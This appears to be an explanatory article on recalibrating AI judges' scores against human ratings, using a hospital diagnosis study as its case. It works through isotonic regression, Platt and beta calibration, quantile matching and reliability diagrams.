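# Recalibrating AI evaluators against human and other outside judgments

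## What an AI judge's score means and what recalibration changes

An AI judge is an AI model that scores or compares the output of other AI systems. Judges are fast and cheap, but their scores often differ from human ratings in consistent ways. Recalibration corrects the scores afterward, without changing the judge. Researchers collect human ratings for a small share of the items, estimate how the judge's scores relate to those ratings, and use that relationship to convert the remaining scores. Weather services correct the output of their forecast models in a similar way.

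### Ten models and 300 hospital patients

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) is an example of this practice. The study compared ten commercial large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) on the records of real inpatients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, including laboratory results and scans. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases and agreed on a diagnosis for each. The team had picked 139 cases roughly at random and the other 161 because the models and the ward doctors disagreed most about them.

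Scoring ten models on 300 cases, with four scores per diagnosis, required more than 10,000 evaluations. That was far too many for the specialists, so the team used Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 as a jury. Each juror compared each diagnosis with the panel's and marked it from 1 to 5 on accuracy, differential diagnosis (the alternatives a doctor considers at admission), clinical reasoning and patient safety. The team then averaged the three jurors' marks. The jury also marked the ward doctors' recorded diagnoses.

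To check the jury, the specialists scored 330 diagnoses on the same scales, 300 from various models and 30 from the ward. The jury scored about one point lower than the specialists. A companion paper, *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), reports that the gap was 0.89 points for accuracy and 1.27 for the differential, and that the jury rarely gave a 5. The team then used isotonic regression to fit twelve increasing curves from the jury's score to the specialist panel's score, one for each juror on each scale, and adjusted all the jury's scores with them. The table shows the effect on a composite of accuracy, differential and safety.

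| Source of the diagnoses | Raw jury score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.35 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.24 | 3.96 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.19 | 3.95 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.93 | 3.80 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.87 | 3.76 |
| Ward doctors | 2.50 | 3.57 |

The average gap between jury and panels fell to zero, as the method guarantees. Individual scores improved less. The typical error (root mean squared error) fell from about 1.4 points to 1.0 for accuracy, and from 1.7 to 1.3 for safety, so a corrected score for one diagnosis can still easily be off by a point.

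The correction also narrowed the differences between systems. Bassett and colleagues report that the variation from best to worst fell from 29% to 13%, which they attribute to the curves raising the marks while the maximum stays at 5. That is probably not the whole explanation, because such a curve predicts the average panel mark at each jury score, and averages vary less than the individual marks behind them.

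This matters most for rare, dangerous errors. Of GPT-5.1's 288 diagnoses, 29 counted as serious safety risks on raw scores with a threshold of 2, but only one did on corrected scores with a threshold of 2.5. Yet Rouillard and colleagues report error rates that imply the specialists gave a safety mark of 1 or 2 to about 95 of the 330 diagnoses they scored. Those 330 came from a wider mix of models, some of them weaker, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, the corrected scores should not be used to estimate how often diagnoses are dangerous.

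The 330 diagnoses the specialists scored included none from four of the ten models, GPT-5.1 among them. The corrected scores for those four rest on the assumption that the jury was as strict with them as with the models the specialists did score. The specialists also disagreed with one another. When a second set of panels re-scored 30 diagnoses, their accuracy marks had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the first panels' (1 would mean identical order), compared with 0.68 for the jury. With only 30 diagnoses, the human figure could lie anywhere from 0.07 to 0.67.

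The panels' own diagnoses were also in doubt. The most senior specialists re-diagnosed the 20 cases on which the models and the original panels disagreed most, and they could see both sides' answers. Judged against these new diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels. *Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), a journal submission from August, reports a 97% probability that an ensemble of three models outperformed the panels on such cases. Cases chosen for disagreement are especially likely to include the panels' mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about the other 280. But the panels' diagnoses likely contained some errors, and the correction pulls the jury towards those diagnoses, including the wrong ones.

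### What a judge returns, and who uses it

The Johannesburg jurors gave ratings, which are numbers on a scale. Other judges answer yes or no. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, three judges each decide whether a reply meets a criterion, and the majority decides the result. A judge can also compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one or, in some cases, declare a tie. Researchers call a group of judges, usually three or more, a jury when the judges vote or their scores are averaged (*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, 2026).

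Any of these verdicts can take the form of a probability. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so a researcher can read off the probability of "yes", or of each grade from 1 to 5. This works only if the judge answers without first writing out its reasoning, because otherwise the probabilities lean towards whatever that reasoning happened to favour. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, deal with this by running the judge several times and counting how often it gives each verdict.

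These forms carry different amounts of information. A choice between two answers shows which one the judge considers better, but not whether either is good. The meaning of a rating of 4 depends on the scoring instructions and how people apply them. Anyone with enough human verdicts can check whether a judge's probabilities are accurate. For example, people should approve about 80% of the answers to which the judge gives an 80% chance of approval.

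Researchers use judges to rank models on benchmarks, and companies use them to decide whether a new version is ready to release. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) notes that a single release can trigger thousands of judge calls, and warns that if scores fall, either the model may have become worse or the judge harsher. Judges are also used to monitor live products. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) refers to hundreds of documented deployments. Developers also use judge scores to pick the best of several candidate answers and to train models.

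### How judges err

The simplest error is a constant offset, where a judge scores too high or too low by the same amount each time. The Johannesburg jury was too strict, but many judges are too lenient. *ROUNDS* (2026), a study of how models revise a diagnosis when new evidence arrives, used GPT-5-mini to decide whether a free-text diagnosis matched a listed disease. Two physicians checked 70 of its decisions, half of them acceptances. The judge rarely missed a valid match, but the physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it accepted. Offsets differ between judges, so *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) fits a separate correction for each one.

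Judges also bunch their scores. Morandi describes a squeezed middle of the scale, and the Johannesburg jury shows a related fault at the top of the scale in its reluctance to give a 5. Bunching hides real differences, and adding a constant to every score does not restore them.

The evidence that AI judges favour long answers is mixed. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers held all summaries to the same length budget, the figure fell to 57%. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on a standard set of chatbot answers and found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for every judge, compared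 with about 0.25 for the newspaper summaries before their length was controlled). *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges preferred longer answers, while one, Claude Sonnet 4, preferred concise ones. The bias seems to depend on the judge and the task, so a correction borrowed from another setting could make matters worse.

Pairwise judges can also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries and allowed no ties, the verdict flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave nearly identical verdicts on every run but still strongly favoured one position, so repeating the same question does not expose this bias. Researchers also check for self-preference, where a judge gives higher marks to its own model family, but Rouillard and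 colleagues found no clear sign of it in their jury.

Whether a judge's bias counts as an error depends on what people prefer. If human readers like longer summaries, a judge that ignores length will agree with them less. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who wants a judge to agree with people should correct the ways it differs from human preferences rather than remove every bias.

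### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example from the hospital study |
|---|---|---|
| Reference judgment | The outside verdict towards which researchers correct the judge | A panel gives a model's diagnosis 4 out of 5 |
| Target quality | What the reference judgment ought to measure, and may measure badly | Whether the diagnosis is right for the patient |
| Anchor set | The items that have both a judge score and a reference judgment | The 330 diagnoses that the panels scored |
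| Recalibration map | The function that turns a raw score into a corrected one | A curve that turns a raw 3 into, say, a 3.8 |
| Calibrated | Items with a given score have, on average, a reference judgment of the same value | Diagnoses with a score of 3 average 3 from the panels |
| Discrimination | How well scores separate better items from worse ones, on whatever scale | Sound diagnoses get higher marks than poor ones, even if all marks are too low |

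Let *J* be the judge's score for an item and *H* the reference judgment. The scores are calibrated if E[*H* | *J* = *j*] = *j* for every score *j*, meaning that the average reference judgment among all items with score *j* is also *j*. If the scores are not calibrated, a recalibration map *g* estimates that average, so that *g*(*j*) ≈ E[*H* | *J* = *j*]. Because the formula does not include the target quality, a perfectly calibrated judge can be wrong about quality wherever the reference is wrong.

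A judge can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rated program code that software had reconstructed, before and after a language model tidied it up. The two ranked the versions similarly (a correlation of 0.77), but the improvement in the judge's ratings was 2.8 times as large as in the human's. With one human rater and 20 pairs, the study cannot show which was nearer the truth, but a check on ranking alone would have missed the disagreement. Conversely, a "judge" that gives every item the average human rating is calibrated but has no discrimination. Morandi uses this example to argue for checking a correction separately on the overall average, on single items and on the spread of scores.

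A recalibration map that never decreases cannot put a worse-scored item above a better-scored one, so it does little to improve discrimination. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 correction methods on five datasets and found that the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. Correction can still change the order of averages over many items. On the hospital study's composite that includes reasoning, o3 scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro before correction (3.25 against 3.28) and above it afterward (3.99 against 3.98). Differences this small mean little, but a league table would show them as a change of rank.

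### Correcting the score, the prompt or the model

Recalibration is one of several ways to bring a judge's verdicts closer to people's. Researchers can instead rewrite the judge's instructions, for example by adding a more detailed scoring guide or a few human-rated examples. When Zarei and colleagues let their judges declare a tie and made them assess each criterion before deciding, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%. New instructions change the verdicts themselves, so they can improve discrimination. They also make any earlier recalibration map obsolete, because it was fitted to verdicts given under the old instructions.

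Retraining changes the model's weights, usually using many human ratings. It can improve agreement, but as Subasic and colleagues note, it takes a new training run whenever the scoring guide, subject area or underlying model changes. Retraining is often impossible for commercial models that companies offer only as a service. The Johannesburg team considered its 330 diagnoses too few for retraining. A recalibration map needs only the scores, and refitting it takes a fraction of a second.

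When only a few human ratings are available, they may be more useful as examples in the judge's prompt than as data for rescaling its scores. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared both uses of the same human-rated items. With fewer than about 40 items, showing them to the judge as examples helped, but rescaling brought no reliable gain.

The word "calibration" causes confusion because papers use it differently. *DistressBench* uses it to mean choosing, from 455 possible three-judge panels, the one that agrees most with clinicians, without correcting any scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical literature, uses it for any procedure that reduces predictable bias or makes scores more stable.

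The Johannesburg team had a simple error to correct, its specialists were trying to get the diagnosis right, and the ten models had not been built to score well with the jury. Few users of AI judges can count on all these conditions, which raises three questions. Do the corrections that weather forecasters use also work on judges, whose errors may vary with the length of an answer or the system that wrote it? What does a correction achieve if the reference judgments are noisy, biased or open to manipulation? Does the correction still hold once developers select answers, or train systems, to raise the corrected score?

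## Fitting an increasing curve from judge score to human rating

Bassett and colleagues chose isotonic regression for the Johannesburg jury because it assumes very little. It requires only that items with higher judge scores get corrected scores at least as high, and within that limit it finds the curve closest to the data. Suppose the anchor items, in order of judge score, have scores *j*₁ < *j*₂ < … < *j*ₙ and human ratings *h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ. Isotonic regression finds the function *g* that minimizes

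(*h*₁ − *g*(*j*₁))² + (*h*₂ − *g*(*j*₂))² + … + (*h*ₙ − *g*(*j*ₙ))²

subject to *g*(*j*₁) ≤ *g*(*j*₂) ≤ … ≤ *g*(*j*ₙ).

An unconstrained best fit would copy every human rating, including its random error. The constraint makes the curve average neighbouring items wherever their human ratings fall as the judge score rises.

### Working the algorithm by hand

The standard way to solve this problem is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which dates from 1955. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana describe it in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (2005). Each item starts in its own group. Wherever one group has a higher value than the next, the algorithm merges the two and gives every item in the merged group the group's average human rating. It stops when no group has a higher value than the next.

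Take eight answers that a judge scored from 2 to 9 on a ten-point scale and that people rated on a five-point scale.

| Judge score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Merge 5 and 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Add 7 to the group | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 5 | 4 |
| Merge 8 and 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

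The human ratings first fall at judge score 5, where a 4 is followed by a 3. Merging those two items gives an average of 3.5. That is still above the next rating, 3, so the item with score 7 joins the group and the average becomes (4 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 3.33. The last two ratings, 5 and 4, merge into 4.5. The bottom row is the recalibration map.

The same answer has a closed form, which Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2020), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, state for whole probability distributions. For average ratings it becomes

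*g*(*j*ᵢ) = max over *k* ≤ *i* of [ min over *m* ≥ *i* of the average of *h*ₖ, …, *h*ₘ ].

The human ratings in the example add up to 24, and so do the fitted values, because each merger replaces some ratings with their average. This is why the Johannesburg correction removed the average gap between jury and panels entirely. For the same reason, Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, put isotonic regression last in a longer correction procedure, which makes the average on the anchor set correct whatever the earlier steps do. This is guaranteed only for the anchor set, and a new batch of answers can have a different average error.

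The correction never reverses the order of two items, but it does tie some of them. Here, the answers that the judge scored 5, 6 and 7 all receive the same corrected score. On these eight items, the ties raise the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.85 to 0.95, because the algorithm merges items where the judge and the people disagreed about the order. The curve was fitted and tested on the same items, so this improvement is not evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

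Flat stretches can be long when data are scarce. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, applied the algorithm to 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and every forecast between about 40% and 81% became 48%. The flat stretches act as bins, and the data determine their number and position, so nobody has to choose them.

When a judge score has no anchor items, software usually estimates its human rating by drawing a straight line between the nearest anchor scores on either side. Beyond the lowest and highest anchor scores, it repeats the nearest fitted value, so in the example a judge score of 10 becomes 4.5, the same as a 9. No evidence supports that rating for a 10. The judge might reserve 10s for flawless answers or give them to long and confident ones.

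The ends of the curve are unreliable even where anchor items exist. In the closed form, the lowest fitted value is the smallest average over any run of items that starts at the first, and the highest is the largest average over any run that ends at the last. Chance therefore tends to make the bottom of the curve too low and the top too high.

### How many distinct scores the judge uses

Most judges give many items the same score, so the algorithm starts from the average human rating at each score and weights it by the number of items with that score. For a judge with a five-point scale, the map consists of five numbers.

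Fitting the curve takes much less data when the judge chooses from a small, fixed set of scores. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the fitted curve's error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, compared with 1/∛*n* when scores can take any value. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many anchor items with the fixed set and eight times as many without it.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, nevertheless warns that isotonic regression overfits when a panel of judges produces only a few distinct scores. This can happen if very few anchor items received some of those scores. Suppose a judge gives a 5 to only one anchor item, and the human rating is also 5. The curve will then map every later 5 to a 5, however lenient the judge usually is. This matters for judges like the Johannesburg jury, which rarely gave a 5. The risk depends on the number of anchor items at each score,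 and in an anchor set of a given size, fewer distinct scores mean more items per score.

Li's evidence for the warning is hard to interpret. The study measured log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily. After isotonic correction, the loss was 0.001 on all four benchmarks, the lowest value that the study's limits on probabilities allow. Overfitting should produce a high loss on held-out items, so this near-perfect result suggests a fault in the data or the split. Such a fault could also explain why beta calibration, described below, raised accuracy on one benchmark from 74% to 99.9%, far more than rescaling a single score could plausibly achieve.

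### Curves with two or three parameters

The simplest alternative is a straight line, *g*(*j*) = *α* + *βj*, with the slope and intercept that minimize the squared error. For the eight answers above, the line is 0.51 + 0.45*j*. It uses all the items to estimate two numbers, so one odd rating affects it less than it affects the isotonic curve. But a line cannot correct a judge that is too strict in the middle of the scale and accurate at both ends. It can also predict a rating outside the scale, as it does here by converting a judge score of 10 to 5.04 out of 5.

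Even a line's slope and intercept can be hard to estimate from few items. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* drew 500 random anchor sets of each size and found no reliable gain from rescaling with fewer than about 40 items. With five anchors, the fits for one family of judges, Gemma 3, failed completely. Morandi compared a neural network, which can reshape the whole distribution of scores, with a line that starts from prior assumptions about its slope and intercept. With 100 anchor items, the line matched the human distribution better, and the two were equally accurate on single items. With 1,500, the network was better on every measure. Both kept the average within 0.08 points of the human average, so checking only the average would not have revealed the difference.

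Platt scaling is designed for reference judgments that are yes or no, such as whether a user approved an answer. It fits an S-shaped curve,

*g*(*j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*Aj* + *B*))),

and chooses *A* and *B* to make the observed yeses and noes as probable as possible. To avoid overconfidence, the method does not aim for exactly 1 and 0. With 10 approvals and 5 rejections in the anchor set, it aims for 0.92 and 0.14. Ratings on a scale can also be handled this way, by converting them to values between 0 and 1 and stretching the fitted curve back afterward.

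Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, show that the S-curve is exactly right when the scores of approved and rejected answers follow two bell curves of the same width. With other score distributions, Platt scaling can make probabilities less accurate. No choice of *A* and *B* produces the straight diagonal that leaves scores unchanged, so the method distorts probabilities that were already accurate. Kull and colleagues give an example in which a classifier's probabilities were nearly right and Platt scaling made them worse.

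Isotonic regression fits a more flexible curve than Platt scaling but needs more data. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested both methods on eight yes-or-no prediction problems, using between 32 and 8,192 items to fit the correction. Below roughly 200 to 1,000 items, Platt scaling had the lower squared error for every type of model they plotted. From 1,000 items on, isotonic regression was always as good or better. When the fitting set was small, either correction made predictions worse for models that were already well calibrated. The models were conventional classifiers with finely graded scores, so these thresholds are probably too high for a judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 5.

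Beta calibration adds a third parameter. It takes a score *s* between 0 and 1, such as the judge's probability of "yes", and fits

*g*(*s*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* ln *s* − *b* ln(1 − *s*) + *c*))).

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the curve leaves every score unchanged, so the method can preserve an accurate judge's scores. With *a* and *b* equal and below 1, it moves extreme probabilities towards the middle, which Platt scaling cannot do when applied directly to the probabilities. Any logistic regression program can fit the curve given ln *s* and −ln(1 − *s*) as inputs. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 need a small adjustment first because their logarithms are infinite.

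Beta calibration can correct a model that counts the same piece of evidence twice, as an example from Kull and colleagues shows. Such a model turns a true probability of 0.8 into 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94. Setting *a* = *b* = ½ and *c* = 0 turns 0.94 back into 0.8, and recovers every other true probability too. A team makes the same mistake when it treats two judges that always agree as independent.

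Kull and colleagues, who developed beta calibration, compared the methods on 41 datasets, the smallest with 96 items, and seven types of classifier. No other method was ever significantly better than beta calibration, which was significantly better than Platt scaling for four of the seven classifier types. Its advantage did not depend much on the size of the dataset. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, points out that beta calibration's three parameters can produce only certain curve shapes, so a judge with badly distorted scores may still need isotonic regression or another method with no fixed shape.

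Li applied beta calibration to panels of AI judges and reports that it needs about 30 labelled items. That figure is unreliable because the software most likely switched to a simpler one-parameter method when given fewer than 30 items. With 20 items, the log losses of beta calibration and the simpler method match to three decimal places on all four benchmarks.

### Predicting the average or matching the spread

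All the curves so far aim at the average human rating for each judge score. Quantile matching has a different aim, which is to give the corrected scores the same distribution as the human ratings. Let *F*_J(*j*) be the share of anchor items that the judge scored *j* or lower, and *F*_H the corresponding share for human ratings. The map is

*g*(*j*) = *F*_H⁻¹(*F*_J(*j*)).

In the example, six of the eight answers have a judge score of 7 or lower. The human ratings, from lowest to highest, are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5. The sixth is 4, so a judge score of 7 becomes 4.

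| Judge score | Human rating | Isotonic regression | Straight line | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.42 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.87 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.32 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.33 | 2.77 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.33 | 3.23 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.33 | 3.68 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.13 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.58 | 5 |
| *Standard deviation* | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| *Mean squared error* | | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

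Quantile matching reproduces the spread of human ratings exactly but has the largest squared error of the three methods. The other two narrow the spread, as the correction did in the hospital study, because they predict the average human rating for each judge score and leave out the variation among items with the same score.

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) tests a simple version of quantile matching, which gives judge scores the same mean and standard deviation as human scores. Its slope is *σ*_H/*σ*_J, the human standard deviation divided by the judge's. The best-fitting straight line has a slope *r* times that, where *r* is the correlation between judge and human scores. If *r* is 0.5, the fitted line produces scores with half the human spread, and its squared error is 25% lower than that of giving every item the average human rating. At the same correlation,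 matching the spread has the same squared error as giving every item the average, and at lower correlations its error is larger.

Matching also makes individual scores too extreme. If *r* = 0.5, the average human rating is 3 and the relationship is linear, items with a matched score of 5 have an average human rating of only 4. Part of the spread in human ratings comes from disagreement between raters, and matching reproduces that noise along with real differences in quality.

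Quantile matching is practical because it does not need paired data. *ActTraitBench* (2026), a test of personality traits in language models, uses it to place judge scores on the scale of a questionnaire that 94 people had filled in about themselves. But the method would produce the same human-looking distribution from a judge that scored at random, so a good match between distributions is no evidence that the judge can tell good answers from bad ones. When people and the judge have scored different items, the method also assumes that the two sets are equally good on average.

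A curve fitted to averages is better than quantile matching for estimating the expected rating of one answer or the average rating of a system, but it is poor for counting how many answers pass a threshold. In the example, people rated three answers 4 or higher, but only two isotonic scores reach 4. Quantile matching also puts three answers at 4 or higher, but people rated one of them, the answer with judge score 7, only 3.

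Isotonic distributional regression, the method of Henzi and colleagues, avoids the dilemma by fitting a separate isotonic curve for every threshold. To count ratings of 4 or more, it replaces each human rating with 1 if the rating is at least 4 and 0 otherwise, then runs the same algorithm. In the example, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1 and 1. They add up to three, the correct count, without singling out one of the three middle answers as the 4. For the hospital study, the method would fit a curve to whether the panel gave a safety mark of 1 or 2, then average the fitted probabilities to estimate how often diagnoses are dangerous.

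### Seventeen methods compared

The broadest test of these corrections on AI judges is the November 2026 comparison by Subasic and colleagues. They used five English-language datasets with five-point human ratings, covering news summaries, multi-turn conversations and answers to various kinds of prompts. The four main judges were two large models (GPT-5 and Kimi K3) and two medium-sized ones (GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B). For every combination of judge, dataset and quality being rated, the team set aside 30% of the items for testing and fitted the corrections on the rest. They ran everything three times.

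The first column of figures below shows the average distance between the corrected score and the human rating on single items. The second shows how much probability would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn the distribution of corrected scores into the distribution of human ratings. The third shows the share of items on which the corrected score and human rating agree exactly. All the values are medians, and those for the uncorrected judge are calculated from the reported improvements.

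| Correction | Average error | Distance between distributions | Exact agreement | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.77 | about 0.36 | about 42% | |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% | 1 |
| Average of nearest anchor items | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% | 3 |
| Neural network inspired by Morandi's | 0.55 | 0.35 | 54% | 8 |
| Straight line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% | 9 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% | 12 |
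| Platt scaling | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% | 16 |

Fourteen of the 17 methods improved significantly on the raw judge. The median rank correlation stayed at 0.494, even for methods that can reorder items, so the gains came from correcting the scale of the judge's scores.

Isotonic regression and Platt scaling moved the distribution of scores further from the human one. This is expected of methods that aim at averages when the rank correlation is about 0.5, so it does not mean that they failed.

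Streaming quantile matching, the method Subasic and colleagues propose, performs best overall. It is quantile matching with a map that updates after every new anchor item. Its clearest lead is in the distance between distributions, which it is built to minimize. On single items it is only 0.02 points better than a straight line. The main error measure, average absolute error, also puts isotonic regression at a disadvantage, because this error is lowest for a method that predicts the median human rating, and isotonic regression predicts the mean. The methods might rank differently on squared error, which the study does not report.

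How the methods were scored may have mattered even more. Some corrections update as anchor items arrive, one at a time or in batches, and the team tested these repeatedly along the way. It tested the others, which fit once to all the data, only once. The detailed results show each method at its best checkpoint, so the updating methods had many chances to do well on the held-out items. All five methods that fit only once finished 12th or lower. The write-up is also inconsistent. Its conclusion counts 15 methods instead of 17 and credits the winner with 11 first places, while the results table shows seven. The study is good evidence that correction helps and that several simple methods perform about equally well, but weaker evidence for how it ranks the methods.

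Weaker judges gained the most. Averaged over all methods, correction closed 84% of the gap in error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, and 70% of the gap between Qwen3-30B and GPT-5. In a further test, three of four small models closed between 35% and 46% of their gaps to the large judges. The gap between the fourth, Qwen3.5-2b, and GPT-5 grew from 0.08 to 0.20 points, though up to a fifth of Qwen3.5-2b's outputs were unreadable. Subasic and colleagues conclude that a cheap judge can often replace an expensive one, which holds if users only need ratings with a low average error. But the gap in error would also vanish if every judge gave every answer the same score, so a small gap does not show that the cheap judge is as good at spotting the better answer.

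For the methods that fit only once, using all the available anchor items instead of 10% of them reduced the error by only 4.3%. Judging from the dataset sizes, 10% was already between 60 and 170 items per curve, so this does not contradict the failures with fewer than 40 items. It also fits the theory for judges with few distinct scores, since 100 items spread over five scores give about 20 for each value on the curve. Morandi's scores could take any value between 1 and 5, which may explain why more data helped there.

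BiGGen Bench was the only dataset on which no correction brought the error down to the target, which was within 5% of the average across all datasets. The target was the same for easy and hard datasets, so missing it does not prove that correction was useless. But Subasic and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. BiGGen Bench tests nine capabilities and has a separate scoring guide for each item. If a 4 means one thing for a piece of reasoning and another for a safety question, no single curve can be right for both. They advise fitting a separate curve for each task or scoring guide, which takes little compute but leaves fewer human ratings for each curve. With one curve per guide on BiGGen Bench, each curve would have almost no ratings to fit.

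## Reliability diagrams and what recalibration cannot repair

The errors that Subasic and colleagues measured are averages over all items, so they cannot show where on the scale a judge goes wrong. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting each score the judge gave (horizontal axis) against the average reference judgment for items with that score (vertical axis). If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the judge was too generous at those scores, and points above it mean the judge was too strict.

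### Why bins make the picture unstable

Weather forecasters use these diagrams for yes-or-no events such as rain. A forecaster who announces only multiples of 10% can count how often it rained after each value. But most forecasting models produce numbers such as 31.7%, and hardly any number occurs twice. The usual solution is to divide the scale into bins of equal width, often ten, and plot one point per bin.

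A reliability diagram can change greatly with the number of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey from the summer of 2016 using nine, ten and eleven bins, and got three very different diagrams. With ten bins, the curve spikes sharply upward at about 25%, which they attribute to having too few cases in a bin.

With ten bins, the 86 cases average fewer than nine per bin. If it rains on half the days, the observed frequency in a bin of nine has a standard error of 17 percentage points. Changing the number of bins also regroups the cases. A forecast of 32% shares a bin with a forecast of 23% when there are nine bins, and with a forecast of 39% when there are ten. An anchor set of 86 human-rated answers would have the same problems, and a developer who tried several numbers of bins could publish the most flattering diagram.

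### Plotting the isotonic fit

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose plotting the isotonic curve instead and using its flat stretches as the bins. They call the method CORP because it is consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. "Consistent" means that the curve approaches the true relationship as data accumulate, provided that relationship never decreases. "Optimally binned" means that no other bins that produce a never-decreasing curve would give more accurate recalibrated probabilities.

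The European weather centre's forecasts for Niamey combine 52 runs of its model. The method shows that when between 9 and 20 of the runs (17% to 38%) predicted rain, it rained on only 12.5% of days. This result and the flat stretch at 48% described earlier show that the centre's system predicted rain too often over much of its range.

A CORP diagram of a judge's raw scores is the same curve as the isotonic recalibration map for those scores. If a team corrects the scores with that map and draws a new diagram from the same anchor items, every point will lie exactly on the diagonal, even if the map is poor. The new diagram is informative only if it is drawn from items that were not used to fit the map.

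Even a perfectly calibrated judge's curve will stray from the diagonal by chance. To find out how far, Dimitriadis and colleagues assume that each score is the true probability, draw a random outcome for each item with that probability, and refit the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 90% of the simulated curves at each score form a *consistency band* around the diagonal. A curve that leaves this band is evidence of miscalibration. A *confidence band* is simulated from the fitted probabilities. It surrounds the fitted curve and shows where the true curve probably lies.

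In tests on artificial data, both kinds of band were about as reliable as they should be, or slightly too wide. But each band's stated reliability applies to one score at a time, so a calibrated judge's curve can fall outside a 90% band somewhere on the scale more than 10% of the time.

### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

The same curve can be used to split a judge's error into parts. Suppose a judge assigns a 0.9 probability of being correct to five answers, three of which are correct, and a 0.3 probability to another five, one of which is correct. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better. The table compares the judge with its recalibrated version and with a constant forecast of the base rate, which is 0.4 because four of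 the ten answers are correct.

| Forecast | First five answers | Other five answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Recalibrated judge | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Base rate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

Dimitriadis and colleagues define three components from these scores:

- miscalibration (MCB) = raw score − recalibrated score = 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05
- discrimination (DSC) = base-rate score − recalibrated score = 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04
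- uncertainty (UNC) = base-rate score = 0.24

The judge's score is then

mean score = MCB − DSC + UNC = 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.25.

Uncertainty depends only on the answers and is largest when half of them are correct. Discrimination is how much the judge's scores make it possible to improve on the base rate, and miscalibration is the part of the error from stating the wrong probabilities. The decomposition also works with log loss and any other *proper* score, meaning one on which a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability.

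The raw judge had a larger error than a forecast of the base rate, 0.4, for every answer, because its miscalibration exceeded its discrimination. Its scores were still informative, since answers with high scores were correct three times as often as those with low scores. Recalibration makes that information usable and brings the error below that of the base-rate forecast.

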